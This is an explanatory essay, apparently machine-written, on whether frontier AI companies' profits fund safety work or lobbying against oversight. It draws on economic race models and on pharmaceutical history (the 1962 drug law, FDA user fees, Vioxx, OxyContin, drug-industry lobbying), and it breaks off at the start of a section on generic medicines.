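# Whether frontier AI profits pay for safety or for resistance to oversight

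## How profit can pay for safety or for fighting rules

A frontier AI company trains AI models that are among the most capable in existence. Few companies can do this, because it takes vast computing power and scarce skilled staff. Their models can cause harm, from a chatbot's bad legal advice to the catastrophes some researchers fear, in which people lose control of an AI system. Lawmakers have begun to write rules for these companies. Some people think a very profitable company can afford costly safety work and has good reason to pay for it, while others think the same profits give it the means and the motive to fight outside rules.

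Economists debated versions of both ideas about drug makers, banks and telephone companies long before large AI models existed. Both can be true, since one company can hire more safety researchers and more lobbyists in the same year. So the dispute is mostly about which kind of spending grows faster when profits rise, and whether one undoes the other.

### Rent, margin and the two kinds of spending

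Most of the argument concerns economic rent, which is profit above what a firm needs to keep supplying its product. Rent usually exists because rivals cannot enter the market. For example, the only coffee stand past security in a small airport might sell $500,000 of coffee a year and spend $100,000 on beans, milk and cups. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of supplying the product, is then 80%. Wages, equipment and the lease cost another $250,000, leaving an accounting profit of $150,000. The owner could earn $60,000 by putting the same time and savings into a café in town, so would keep the stand open for that much. The other $90,000 is rent. If the airport let in a second stand, prices would fall and most of the rent would disappear.

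An AI company can have a high gross margin on every answer it sells and still report a loss, because gross margin excludes research spending, including the training of the next model. It can also lose money now while its investors expect large rents later. Franchise value is economists' term for the present value of the profits a firm expects to earn if it stays in business. A company with no spare cash can have an enormous franchise value, and it will then behave like a company with a lot to lose.

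Safety spending covers the money, staff and computing power that a company uses to find and reduce harm from its product, plus the revenue it gives up by delaying or withholding that product. If a company delays a release for a month of extra testing, its safety spending includes the testers' time and the month of lost sales. Training a customer-service chatbot not to invent refund policies is a borderline case. It reduces harm, but customers pay for it, and a company with no rents would probably still do it.

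Oversight means checks by outsiders with some power to compel, such as regulators, courts, auditors and legislatures. Resistance is whatever a company spends or does to block, weaken, delay or escape those checks, including lobbying against a bill, funding the bill's opponents at election time, suing the regulator or asking for a cap on damages. Lobbying is not always resistance, because a company can also lobby for a rule. Its managers may believe in the rule or want to stop rivals from undercutting the company's safety work. They may also expect the rule to burden smaller competitors more or to displace a stricter one. Readers cannot tell these motives apart from the sum in a lobbying report, but they sometimes can from the wording the company asked for.

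### Why profit might go to safety

Spare cash is the most obvious way for profit to support safety, and probably the weakest. Safety work competes with training models and serving customers for the same chips and engineers, and a company short of money has to favour whatever pays back soonest. A rich company can afford to do more, but having the money doesn't give it a reason to spend it on safety. Spare cash matters where managers already want to do safety work and lack the means.

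Fear of losing future profits is a more reliable motive because it doesn't depend on goodwill. If a serious accident would drive away customers or bring on a shutdown, a company with a large franchise value (the value of its expected future profits) has more to lose and should spend more on prevention. Michael Keeley's study of American banks, discussed later with the statistical tests, is the classic attempt to find this effect in data. The motive applies only to accidents that would hurt the company itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of AI risks, points out that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and that many AI harms fall on third parties.

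Rents can also remove the need to hurry. According to the same review, a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. A company with a secure lead risks less by waiting. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants in a simulated race were more likely to choose unsafe development over safe development when they were behind. This evidence is only suggestive, because participants in a game have no shareholders or products. The effect also depends on where the rent comes from. Long contracts or a trusted brand let a company slow down for a while. But if customers pay only for whichever model is currently best, a rich company has as much reason to rush as a poor one, because it loses the rent as soon as it pauses.

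### Why profit might go to resistance

A rule that takes a tenth of a company's future profits costs more when those profits are larger. A richer company therefore has a stronger motive to oppose the rule, and more money to fight it. The harder question is why the public, which has far more votes, does not reliably win.

The standard answer comes from the economist Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), which disputed the view that pressure groups generally counterbalance one another. Olson argued that some groups are better able to organise than others. Everyone in a group gains from a lobbying victory whether or not they helped pay for it, so each member is tempted to let the others pay. Small groups suffer less from this, according to UC San Diego lecture slides on the argument, because they cost less to organise, each contribution makes more difference, and each member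 gets a larger share of the benefit. In a concentrated industry, the biggest firm may gain so much that it pays for the whole campaign even if the others contribute nothing. Millions of people who would each be slightly safer under an AI law are harder to organise, because each has little to gain and can add little to the effort.

The evidence for Olson's theory of collective action is weaker than his fame suggests. *The Logic of Private and Collective Action* (*American Journal of Political Science*, 2005) says in its abstract that the theory has poor empirical support in explaining business political activity, where it should work best. That may matter little for frontier AI, because when a handful of companies each have billions at stake, any one of them has reason to lobby alone.

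George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that firms often want regulation. He proposed that, as a rule, an industry acquires regulation and the regulation works mainly for the industry's benefit. The state can offer an industry subsidies, help against substitute products, and price-fixing, but Stigler emphasised control over entry. A licence requirement keeps newcomers out, whereas a cash subsidy attracts them and must be shared with them. The US Civil Aeronautics Board, for example, had not let any new trunk airline start since its creation in 1938, and Stigler credited the federal deposit insurer's power over new banks with cutting the rate of entry into commercial banking by 60%. Weight limits on trucks also followed commercial interests. Texas and Louisiana limited trucks to 7,000-pound loads if they served two or more railway stations, and so competed with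 the trains, but allowed 14,000 pounds if they served only one.

Later writers call this regulatory capture, meaning that rules or regulators come to serve the industry they are meant to restrain. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, note that Stigler never used the phrase in his article. According to an article in ProMarket, an online magazine on business and politics, the United States scrapped much of its entry and price regulation in trucking, airlines, natural gas and telecommunications in the 1970s and early 1980s, even though the rules supposedly favoured the firms already in those industries. Stigler's theory has trouble explaining this, and it does not obviously explain the wave of consumer and environmental rules in the 1970s either.

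A more defensible claim is that a rule can improve health or safety on balance and still hamper competition. The economist Sam Peltzman accepts this, according to the blog Conversable Economist (2022). Large drug companies can afford to prove a medicine safe and effective far more easily than small ones can, and the American bank reforms of 2010 cost enough to push many smaller banks out of the market. So a costly safety rule backed by a leading AI company may benefit both the public and the company.

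### A worked example with invented numbers

Every number in this example is invented. It shows how the incentives fit together and measures nothing.

Suppose a safety measure lowers the chance of a serious accident by 1 percentage point. An accident would cost the company 30% of its franchise value, as customers leave and products come off the market, plus $5 billion in liability, the damages it must pay to others. The measure is then worth

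0.01 × (0.30 × franchise value + $5 billion)

to the company. With a franchise value of $100 billion that comes to 1% of $35 billion, or $350 million. With a franchise value of $5 billion it comes to 1% of $6.5 billion, or $65 million. If the accident would cost society as a whole $500 billion, the same measure is worth $5 billion to society.

Suppose lawmakers are considering a rule that would cost either company 10% of its franchise value, and a lobbying campaign would cut the rule's chance of passing by 5 percentage points. The campaign is worth 0.05 × 0.10 × franchise value, or $500 million to the rich company and $25 million to the poor one.

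| What the company buys | Worth to a company with $100 billion franchise value | Worth to a company with $5 billion franchise value | Worth to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| The safety measure | $350 million | $65 million | $5 billion |
| Lobbying against the rule | $500 million | $25 million | Depends on the rule |
| The safety measure, if the company faces no liability | $300 million | $15 million | $5 billion |

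Profit raises a company's return on both safety and fighting rules. If the safety measure and the campaign against rules cost $200 million each, the rich company buys both and the poor one buys neither. If the safety measure costs $1 billion, neither company buys it, although it would be worth $5 billion to society. This gap between the measure's value to a company and its value to society is the usual argument for regulation. A larger franchise value narrows the gap but leaves most of it.

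The return to lobbying also grows faster in this example. A company with twenty times the franchise value gets twenty times as much from the campaign but only about five times as much from the safety measure, because the liability bill stays at $5 billion. The two returns are equal at a franchise value of $25 billion. Which return is larger depends on the chosen figures, so the logic alone doesn't establish either view for every company. If the rule cost 5% of franchise value instead of 10%, the campaign would be worth $250 million to the richer company, and the safety measure would still return more.

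Companies can also lobby to reduce their liability, which directly weakens their incentive to invest in safety. Without the $5 billion in liability, the safety measure would lose 14% of its value to the rich company and 77% of its value to the poor one. The poor company's incentive is probably even weaker than the table suggests, because a firm worth $5 billion, with no other assets and no insurance, cannot lose $6.5 billion. It would go bankrupt and leave victims with the rest of the bill, so the measure is worth at most $50 million to it. Courts can collect from a rich company, an advantage of wealth that slogans on either side tend to leave out.

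*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) examines how much liability a single company should bear when it is deciding when to release a risky AI product. The company's timing matches society's interest only if the share of the harm it pays for equals the share of the benefit it keeps as profit. For example, a company that captures a fifth of the product's benefits should pay for a fifth of the harm. A company that captures more of the benefit should therefore carry more of the liability, so a successful campaign to cap liability moves its share in the wrong direction just as profits grow.

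The $500 billion figure is for a serious but limited accident. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, starts from the roughly $10 million at which American policymakers value a life, and calculates that a person would be willing to pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death. Over the whole US population, that is tens of trillions of dollars. None of it enters the company's side of the calculation, so the $350 million would stay the same even if society's loss were a hundred times larger.

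### When companies race

The discussion so far has considered a single company without rivals. The best-known argument about rivals is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In its model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity, or how much the team minds losing.

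When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of *s* = μ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1, where μ is how much capability matters, *e* is the enmity between teams and *n* is the number of teams. With μ and *e* both at 1, the risk of disaster is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. Halving the enmity cuts the two-team risk to zero. If the two teams in the first case know their own capability, or everyone's, the risk rises from 50% to 67%. Adding teams raises the risk in most versions of the model, but lowers it when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal.

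Nobody in this model earns profits before the race ends, so it doesn't show what a rich company does with its money. Economists returned to the subject in 2026 with models that come closer. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental work. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the risk of catastrophe reverses at a critical number of firms. According to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, extra resources may improve safety when there are few firms. Past the critical number, firms keep racing even though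 they expect AGI to do them more harm than good, since a rival's catastrophe would hit them anyway. Of the theoretical work, this comes closest to a direct answer on how spare cash affects safety, and the answer depends on how many firms are competing.

It also suggests a motive for supporting rules that differs from the one Stigler described. A company may want a law that slows everyone because it would fall behind if it slowed down alone. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) recount in *Racing to Ruin* that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that he thought he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that such an agreement would be very hard to enforce. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two competing firms push a dangerous technology at least as far as a monopolist would. If each sees immediately when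 the other stops, both stop at or before a definite point. If they find out too slowly, they may race until disaster is certain, and they always do if trust is low enough. Knowing that a rival has stopped mostly helps, unlike knowing who is ahead, which Armstrong and colleagues found harmful. At middling levels of trust, however, faster detection can tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

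The most useful model for the question of profit is Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. Each AI company chooses how much of its computing power goes to making models more capable, with 5% fixed for safety and the rest serving customers. A catastrophe at any company wipes out all of them. If none occurs, every company keeps a secure value, and one of them also wins a prize for commercial leadership, with better odds for arriving early. A company accepts another month of delay only if the month reduces the accumulated hazard by at least

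*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

where *N* is the number of companies, *r* the monthly discount rate, κ the advantage from a month's head start and π the prize's share of the industry's total future value. For three companies this comes to 8.3% a month. Companies acting under one common rule would accept the delay for 0.25%.

That expression depends on how future value is split between the prize, which only the winner gets, and the secure value, which every survivor keeps. It doesn't depend on the total, so multiplying both by ten doesn't change how the companies race. When the prize falls from half of future value to a quarter, companies cut the share of computing power they devote to capability research from 50% to about 8%, and the chance of catastrophe drops from 75% to 49%. Whether having "a lot to lose" makes AI companies cautious or hasty therefore depends on whether they would keep those profits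 without winning the race.

Gan's percentages are illustrative. The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of competition so that three companies would put half their computing power into research. With these inputs, the risk is 53% with two companies and 81% with four or five, while a common rule lowers it to 6%. Restraint by one company achieves only 27% of what the common rule would, because its rivals slow down only part of the way. Raising every company's safety share from 5% to 25% of computing power lowers the risk only to 54%, because the companies use some of the added safety as room to go faster. If something similar holds in practice, a large safety budget is weak evidence that the industry is safer.

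Most of these models concern catastrophe, but for everyday failures competition can increase investment in safety. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models one provider selling an AI model to several rival businesses, such as travel agencies with booking chatbots. These businesses bear the cost when the model misbehaves, and they generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The provider may invest too little, because it recovers only part of the value of its safety work through the fees it negotiates. Tsoy does not cover catastrophic risks. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, Pinter (2026) cautions that people are not necessarily better off when all firms spend more on checking their AI agents, although a small coordinated shift of money from computing capacity to checking can help.

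### Evidence that would separate the two views

Both views predict that richer companies will spend more on both safety and politics, so finding that they do would not show which view is right. More useful evidence would include the following.

- What a company does when its profits change for reasons outside its control, such as a rival's collapse or the end of a patent. If safety spending follows the money up and down while political spending stays flat, the first view gains. The reverse pattern favours the second.

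- Whether the company pays for safety that earns it nothing. Delaying a finished product, or publishing an outside test that went badly, costs money with no obvious customer to recover it from. Better refund advice from a chatbot does not qualify.

- Whether safety spending and release delays hold up once a competitor draws level. If they shrink, what protected them was the lead, and profit alone would not have done it.

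- Which rules the company supports, clause by clause. Backing a rule that costs it real money and exempts small newcomers is hard to square with Stigler. A rule that small rivals cannot afford to follow fits him well, whatever its merits for safety.

- Its position on liability. A company that really is careful because it has so much to lose expects few accidents, so full liability should cost it relatively little. Heavy lobbying for a cap suggests that it expects to need one, or that it fears courts will blame it for harms it did not cause. Internal risk estimates could tell those two apart, but outsiders rarely see them unless a court or a regulator can demand them.

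## Brand-name medicines: high margins, compulsory trials and heavy lobbying

Companies that sell brand-name medicines earn high margins, pay for large human trials and lobby the US government more heavily than any other industry. They are a useful first case because a 1962 law required them to prove that a drug works before selling it. The tests they ran before that law, and those they still run slowly when sales don't depend on the results, give some idea of what companies use their profits for without that pressure.

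### How a patent creates rent

A patent gives an inventor the sole right to sell an invention for 20 years from the date of application. Patents protect medicines unusually well, because a molecule is easy to define and a rival with a slightly different one must run its own trials. After a company develops a pill, each additional one may cost only a few cents to make, so most of the price is gross margin. When the patent ends, generic makers, whose thin margins cause their own quality problems, copy the pill, and most of the excess profit disappears.

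Companies apply for patents years before they can sell anything. *Factors Related to Small- and Mid-Capitalization Pharmaceutical Company Success* suggests that the best profits may last less than ten years. Whiteman (2025), in *Hundreds of Lobbyists Hired to Undermine Drug Price Negotiations*, written for the consumer group Public Citizen, says pills typically have 12 to 14 years before generics arrive. On either estimate, an extra year of testing shortens the protected sales period, and the company loses that time at the end, when a successful drug often sells best. Since 1984 US law has restored up to five years of the lost time, which reduces this penalty for careful testing.

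*Profitability of Large Pharmaceutical Companies Compared With Other Large Public Companies* (Ledley and colleagues, 2020) used annual accounts from 2000 to 2018 to compare 35 large drug makers with 357 other companies in the S&P 500. The median gross margin was 76.5% for the drug makers and 37.4% for the others. Net margin, which is what remains after research, marketing, interest and tax, was 13.8% for the drug makers and 7.7% for the others. Among companies that reported research spending, and after adjusting for company size and year, the gap in gross margin was still about 30 percentage points, but the gap in net margin shrank to 3.6 points and was barely statistically significant.

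So a gross margin of 76.5% greatly overstates the industry's rent. Some of the remaining profit compensates investors for the risk that a drug fails, and a sample of large companies leaves out most of the firms whose drugs failed. But a company makes decisions about one drug at a time. Once it has spent the research money and the drug sells well, any warning, price cut or withdrawal puts nearly all the remaining revenue at risk.

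### The 1962 law

Before 1962, an American drug maker had to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe, but not that it worked. It could start selling the drug after 60 days unless the agency objected.

The law that changed this began as an attempt to lower drug prices. Senator Estes Kefauver opened hearings on the drug industry in 1959 and proposed making companies license their patented drugs to competitors after three years. Senators removed the licensing plan. Then, in the summer of 1962, Americans learned that thalidomide, a sedative sold widely in Europe, had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, and that one FDA reviewer's doubts had kept it off the US market. Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments without a dissenting vote, tightening the testing requirements for drugs but leaving the industry's patents intact.

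Companies now had to provide "substantial evidence" of effectiveness from well-controlled studies and wait for FDA approval before selling a drug. They also had to report side effects, meet manufacturing standards and get consent from people in trials.

The FDA then reviewed drugs it had allowed onto the market between 1938 and 1962. By 1984 it had examined 3,443 products and found 1,051 ineffective. This is probably the best evidence of what the industry did when trials of effectiveness weren't compulsory. Many of the makers could have afforded proper trials, and doctors would have liked to know the results, but a company whose product already sold had little to gain from finding out that it didn't work.

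In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, Peltzman (1973) found that the number of new drugs per year fell by more than half after the 1962 law, and concluded that patients lost more from drugs that never reached the market than they gained from better evidence. Critics replied that fewer new drugs were being introduced in other countries too, so the law could explain only part of the drop.

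Patents and compulsory trials depend on each other. Trial results are expensive to produce and cheap for others to rely on, so few companies would pay for trials without protection from copying. Because every company must run trials, none can gain an advantage by skipping them. A common rule is meant to work the same way in Gan's model of AI companies, where restraint by a single company achieves much less.

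Accelerated approval gives a rough idea of what happens when companies can sell a drug before finishing its trials. The FDA approves the drug on early evidence, usually on condition that the company completes a confirmatory trial afterwards. *Delays in Confirmatory Trials*, a 2022 report by the US health department's Office of Inspector General, found such trials incomplete for 104 of 278 drug applications, and about a third of the 104 had passed their original completion dates. Companies aren't to blame for every delay, since patients hesitate to join a trial if they can already get the drug. But the companies were already earning revenue from these drugs, which they weren't when they ran the earlier trials on time. In December 2022, Congress responded by letting the FDA require that the confirmatory trial be under way before approval.

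### Fees that pay the regulator

By the late 1980s the FDA had too few reviewers, and drug companies and AIDS patients both complained about the delays. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 let the agency charge companies for reviewing applications, and in return the FDA accepted deadlines. The fee for an application with clinical data was above $4 million in fiscal year 2025, and industry fees now cover about two-thirds of the cost of the FDA's work on human drugs. Congress renews the program every five years, after the agency and the industry negotiate new targets.

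Supporters say that the fees make the companies that profit from approval pay for careful review, and that a company owes the fee whether or not the FDA approves its drug. The General Accounting Office (2002), Congress's auditor, found in *Effect of User Fees on Drug Approval Times, Withdrawals, and Other Agency Activities* that the median approval time for standard new drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. Philipson and colleagues (2005), in *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, estimated that earlier access saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They put the loss from drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons at no more than 56,000 years.

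An agency may come to treat the companies that fund it as customers. For its first decade, the user-fee law also barred the FDA from spending fees on monitoring drugs already on sale, so the money strengthened only the part of the agency that companies wanted to be faster. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were several times as likely to be withdrawn later for safety reasons as drugs approved at other times. FDA staff disputed the result using the agency's own data. An article for emergency physicians, *U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, reports a Union of Concerned Scientists survey in which 18.4% of responding FDA scientists said they had been asked, for non-scientific reasons, to leave out or alter information or conclusions. Most scientists who received the survey didn't answer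 it, and the figure doesn't show that fees led to the requests.

The evidence against deadlines is therefore stronger than the evidence against industry funding itself. A legislature could keep the fees and drop or loosen the deadlines, which is relevant to proposals to fund AI regulators through industry fees.

### Vioxx

Merck began selling Vioxx, a painkiller for arthritis, in 1999. Older painkillers such as naproxen can cause stomach bleeding, and Merck had designed Vioxx to avoid this. It ran a trial called VIGOR to prove the advantage, giving 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis either Vioxx or naproxen for a median of nine months. Bombardier and colleagues (2000) published the results in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Vioxx roughly halved the rate of serious stomach and upper-gut problems, from 4.5 to 2.1 per 100 patient-years. But 0.4% of the patients on Vioxx had heart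 attacks, compared with 0.1% of those on naproxen.

Merck's explanation was that naproxen had protected people's hearts. This had some basis, since naproxen, like aspirin, makes blood less likely to clot. But naproxen would have had to prevent about three-quarters of heart attacks, and aspirin prevents only around a quarter to a third. In March 2000, before the results came out, Merck's head of research had written in an internal email that the heart effects were "clearly there". Merck later said that trials comparing Vioxx with a placebo had reassured it.

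The published article also left out three heart attacks among the patients on Vioxx, which would have raised the count from 17 to 20, compared with four on naproxen. The journal's editors reported this in 2005 and said that at least two authors had known about them months before publication. Merck replied that the three heart attacks had occurred after the trial's planned cut-off date for heart events.

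Merck kept promoting the drug, spending more than $100 million a year on advertising to the public. Documents released by congressional investigators show that it told its sales staff not to discuss VIGOR's heart results with doctors. In September 2001 the FDA sent Merck a warning letter for playing down those results. The heart findings were added to the drug's label in April 2002, but without the FDA's most prominent type of warning. Sales of the drug in 2003 were $2.5 billion. The cardiologist Eric Topol complained in *Failing the Public Health* (2004) that Merck had never run a trial designed to measure the heart risk, and that the FDA had never required one.

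Proof that Vioxx raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes came from a Merck trial designed to test whether the drug could prevent growths in the colon. Among the 2,586 people in the trial, heart attacks, strokes and similar events were about twice as common on Vioxx as on a placebo. Because the comparison was with a placebo, naproxen could not explain the difference. Merck withdrew the drug on 30 September 2004, and its shares fell by more than a quarter that day.

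*Risk of Acute Myocardial Infarction and Sudden Cardiac Death* (Graham et al., 2005) estimated that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. The estimate was extrapolated from trial results to national use, so the true number could be well outside that range, but even a much lower figure would make Vioxx one of the worst drug disasters in US history. In 2007 Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion, slightly less than two years of Vioxx sales at the 2003 rate, to settle most of the lawsuits without admitting fault. In 2011 Merck paid another $950 million and pleaded guilty to a criminal charge of promoting Vioxx for a use that the FDA had not yet approved.

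Merck had an enormous franchise value (the value of its expected future profits) and lost a large part of it. If rich companies are careful because they have a lot to lose, Merck should have acted in 2000. One possible reason it didn't is that a strong warning would certainly have reduced sales immediately, while a scandal was only a possibility and might come under different managers. But Merck also paid for both of the trials that revealed the danger. It ran them to win new claims for the drug, and without that commercial motive doctors might have taken much longer to notice a rise in something as common as heart attacks.

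### OxyContin

Purdue Pharma, a private company owned by the Sackler family, launched the opioid painkiller OxyContin in 1996. The FDA had approved a label saying that the tablet's slow release of the drug "is believed to reduce" its potential for abuse. Purdue had no study showing this. The FDA official who oversaw the review later took a job at Purdue.

Purdue's sales representatives told doctors that the risk of addiction to OxyContin was below 1%. *Corporate Profits and the Health of Americans* links hundreds of thousands of deaths to the marketing of opioids that companies such as Purdue described as non-addictive, though many of those deaths involved other companies' products or illegal drugs. Van Zee (2009) reports in *The Promotion and Marketing of OxyContin* that the drug's annual sales rose from $48 million in 1996 to almost $1.1 billion in 2000, and that Purdue spent $200 million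 on marketing in 2001. In 2007 a Purdue company pleaded guilty to misleading doctors and paid about $600 million. Over the following decade Purdue's owners, the Sacklers, took more than $10 billion out of the company, some of which was used to pay taxes. Purdue pleaded guilty to further federal crimes in 2020, and in November 2025 a bankruptcy judge approved a settlement worth about $7.4 billion.

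*Politics of pain* (Associated Press and Center for Public Integrity, 2016) found that opioid makers and allied groups spent more than $880 million on lobbying and campaign contributions between 2006 and 2015, while groups campaigning for limits on prescribing spent about $4 million. The larger figure includes everything those companies lobbied on, so the share spent on opioid rules is unknown. A clearer example is a 2016 federal law that made it harder for the Drug Enforcement Administration to freeze suspicious opioid shipments. Drug distributors and manufacturers had lobbied for it, and Congress passed it by unanimous consent.

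An old and rather clumsy form of oversight seems to have reduced overdose deaths. When OxyContin arrived, five states required doctors to prescribe such drugs on triplicate forms and send one copy to the state. Purdue expected doctors there to prescribe less, so it put less effort into selling to them. Alpert and colleagues (2022), in *Origins of the Opioid Crisis and Its Enduring Impacts*, calculated that other states would have had 36% fewer drug overdose deaths between 1996 and 2017 if their initial exposure to OxyContin had been as low. This is strong evidence that the marketing mattered, although the five states, which included California, New York and Texas, differed from the rest in other ways.

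### What drug companies lobby about

The standard account of the industry's political spending is *Lobbying Expenditures and Campaign Contributions by the Pharmaceutical and Health Product Industry* (Wouters, 2020). From 1999 to 2018, the industry spent $4.7 billion on federal lobbying, an average of $233 million a year in 2018 dollars and more than any other industry. It gave another $414 million to federal campaigns and $877 million to state campaigns. These totals also cover medical devices, dietary supplements and the firms that manage drug benefits for insurers, but 17 of the 20 biggest spenders on lobbying were drug makers or their trade groups.

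Lobbying spending has risen since, to $373.7 million in 2022, according to Pink Sheet's *Pharma Spent Record Amount on Lobbying in 2022*, and $388 million in 2024, according to Shaw's *Pharmaceutical Industry on Pace for Record Lobbying Spending* (2025). OpenSecrets' *Drug companies involved in TrumpRx boosted lobbying by 23%* (2026) reports $457.3 million for 2025 and more than $131 million for the first quarter of 2026. In 2018 dollars, the 2025 total is about $355 million, above the earlier peak of $318 million in 2009. Bloomberg Government's *Pharma Lobby Threads Needle as Trump Agenda Challenges Industry* counts only drug manufacturers and their trade groups, and reports a little over $150 million for 2024.

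Over the 20 years Wouters studied, lobbying and campaign money came to about 0.1% of what Americans spent on prescription drugs, or roughly $300 million a year. By a recent cost estimate, that would take two or three drug candidates through clinical trials. Political spending at this level takes little money away from safety work.

Federal reports don't state which side a company took or how much it spent on each issue, so nobody can divide the totals precisely between price and safety. But the timing and targets of the spending suggest that most of it concerned price. Three-quarters of the industry's state-level contributions went to campaigns over ballot measures. Wouters found that the industry gave $197 million in California in 2005 and $123 million in 2016, years when voters there rejected measures meant to lower drug costs. The industry gave $61 million in Ohio in 2017, when voters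 rejected a similar measure.

The longest fight has been over whether Medicare, the public health insurance scheme for older Americans, can negotiate drug prices. A 2003 law barred it from doing so, and the congressman who crafted the law soon became head of PhRMA, the main drug trade group. PhRMA backed the 2010 health reform only after the Obama administration and a leading senator had promised to keep negotiation out of it. The industry lost in 2022, when Congress let Medicare negotiate prices for some of its most expensive drugs.

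The third round of Medicare price negotiations covers 13 drugs and will save an estimated $9.2 billion, or 45%, when it takes effect in 2028 (McCrear 2026, *CMS Sets Negotiated Prices for 13 More Medicare Drugs for 2028*). Gilead expects the new price for a single HIV drug to cut its sales by about $1.5 billion (Robinson 2026, *Medicare Announces Price Cuts for 13 Costly Drugs*). These sums are so much larger than PhRMA's 2025 lobbying budget, a record $38.2 million, that it is unclear why the industry doesn't spend more.

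Whiteman examined lobbying in the first nine months of 2025 on three bills to narrow the negotiations, and counted 545 pairings of a lobbyist with a client, 501 of which involved clients that supported the bills. Congress passed one of the bills that July. It exempts more drugs for rare diseases from negotiation or delays their negotiation, which is worth over $8 billion to companies. A federal appeals court rejected PhRMA's constitutional challenge to the negotiations in August 2026, according to *PhRMA Sues to Block CMS Most Favored Nation Model for Part B* (Grossi, 2026). In October PhRMA sued again, this time over a plan to tie some Medicare prices to those in 19 other countries.

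On safety, by contrast, no large drug company campaigns to abolish compulsory trials, which keep out cheaper rivals and give doctors a reason to trust new products. Companies do argue about particular decisions, and they have begun to do so more openly. *Pharma lobbyists focus on a surprising new target* (Payne and Lawrence, 2026) describes companies taking complaints about the FDA to the White House, which many lobbyists would once have thought improper. After the FDA refused to review a flu vaccine from Moderna, the company's lobbyists complained to the White House and the agency reversed itself, although a White House spokesman denied any involvement. Lobbyists told the reporters that their clients wanted a fair hearing and were not pushing substandard products.

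Many of the same companies would prefer a stable FDA that politicians leave alone. Jake Auchincloss, a congressman whose district is full of drug companies, told Payne and Lawrence that the industry could have lobbied for this together, but that its members went to the White House one by one to make their own deals. This is Olson's collective action problem in a rich and concentrated industry, since a sound regulator benefits even the drug companies that do nothing to defend it.

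### Whether the profits pay for research

Drug companies usually answer complaints about their profits by saying that the profits fund new medicines. PhRMA argues in its October lawsuit that companies rely on market pricing to support investment and innovation, according to Morningstar's *Pharmaceutical Group Sues Trump Administration to Block Medicare Drug-Pricing Rule* (2026).

*Drug Prices are out of control* (2026), from CSRxP, which campaigns for lower prices, responds with a breakdown of revenue at the ten largest drug makers. Of each dollar, 18 cents goes to research, 25 cents to profit, and 19 cents to advertising, sales and administration. These figures show the companies could pay for more research, but they don't refute the industry's argument, because investors fund research in the hope of future profits. The useful question is how many fewer drugs would be developed if expected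 profits fell.

Economists disagree widely about how much a larger market increases the number of new drugs. *Market Size in Innovation* (Acemoglu and Linn, 2004) estimated that a market 1% larger brings at least 4% more new drugs, while *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation* (Dubois and colleagues, 2015) put the increase at about 0.23%. In 2023, the Congressional Budget Office predicted that the Medicare negotiations would reduce the number of drugs reaching the market over 30 years by 13 out of about 1,300, or 1%. The industry expects a much larger loss. Neither forecast can be checked for years, because drugs now in trials began development before the law passed.

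The cost of research is also in dispute. *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* used contract prices for clinical trials and put the average clinical cost at $117.4 million per drug candidate. The most widely cited estimate, which relies on companies' self-reported figures, is $339.3 million. The two estimates also assume different success rates and trial lengths, so the gap does not prove that companies inflated their figures. Neither estimate includes the cost of failed candidates, which makes up much of the cost of each successful drug.

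So the reply is partly right: lower profits would probably mean somewhat fewer new drugs. But it applies to research into products that a company hopes to sell, and much less to research that might stop a product from selling. A $300 million trial of Vioxx's heart risk would have cost about six weeks of the drug's 2003 sales. After Merck withdrew Vioxx, the FDA required Pfizer to run such a trial on Celebrex, a similar painkiller. Pfizer paid for the trial, which had 24,081 patients. *Cardiovascular Safety of Celecoxib, Naproxen, or Ibuprofen for Arthritis* (Nissen et al., 2016) reported that Celebrex at moderate doses was no worse for the heart than naproxen or ibuprofen, the two older drugs.

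## Generic medicines: what thin margins do to quality

If high profits pay for safety, companies without them should be more careless. Generic medicines offer a way to check this. They come from the same industry as Vioxx and OxyContin and answer to the same regulator, but patents no longer protect their margins. The evidence suggests that low prices do lead some manufacturers to neglect their factories. But raising prices alone would be an expensive way to fix this, because buyers can't tell a careful factory from a careless one.

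### Why buyers can't pay for quality

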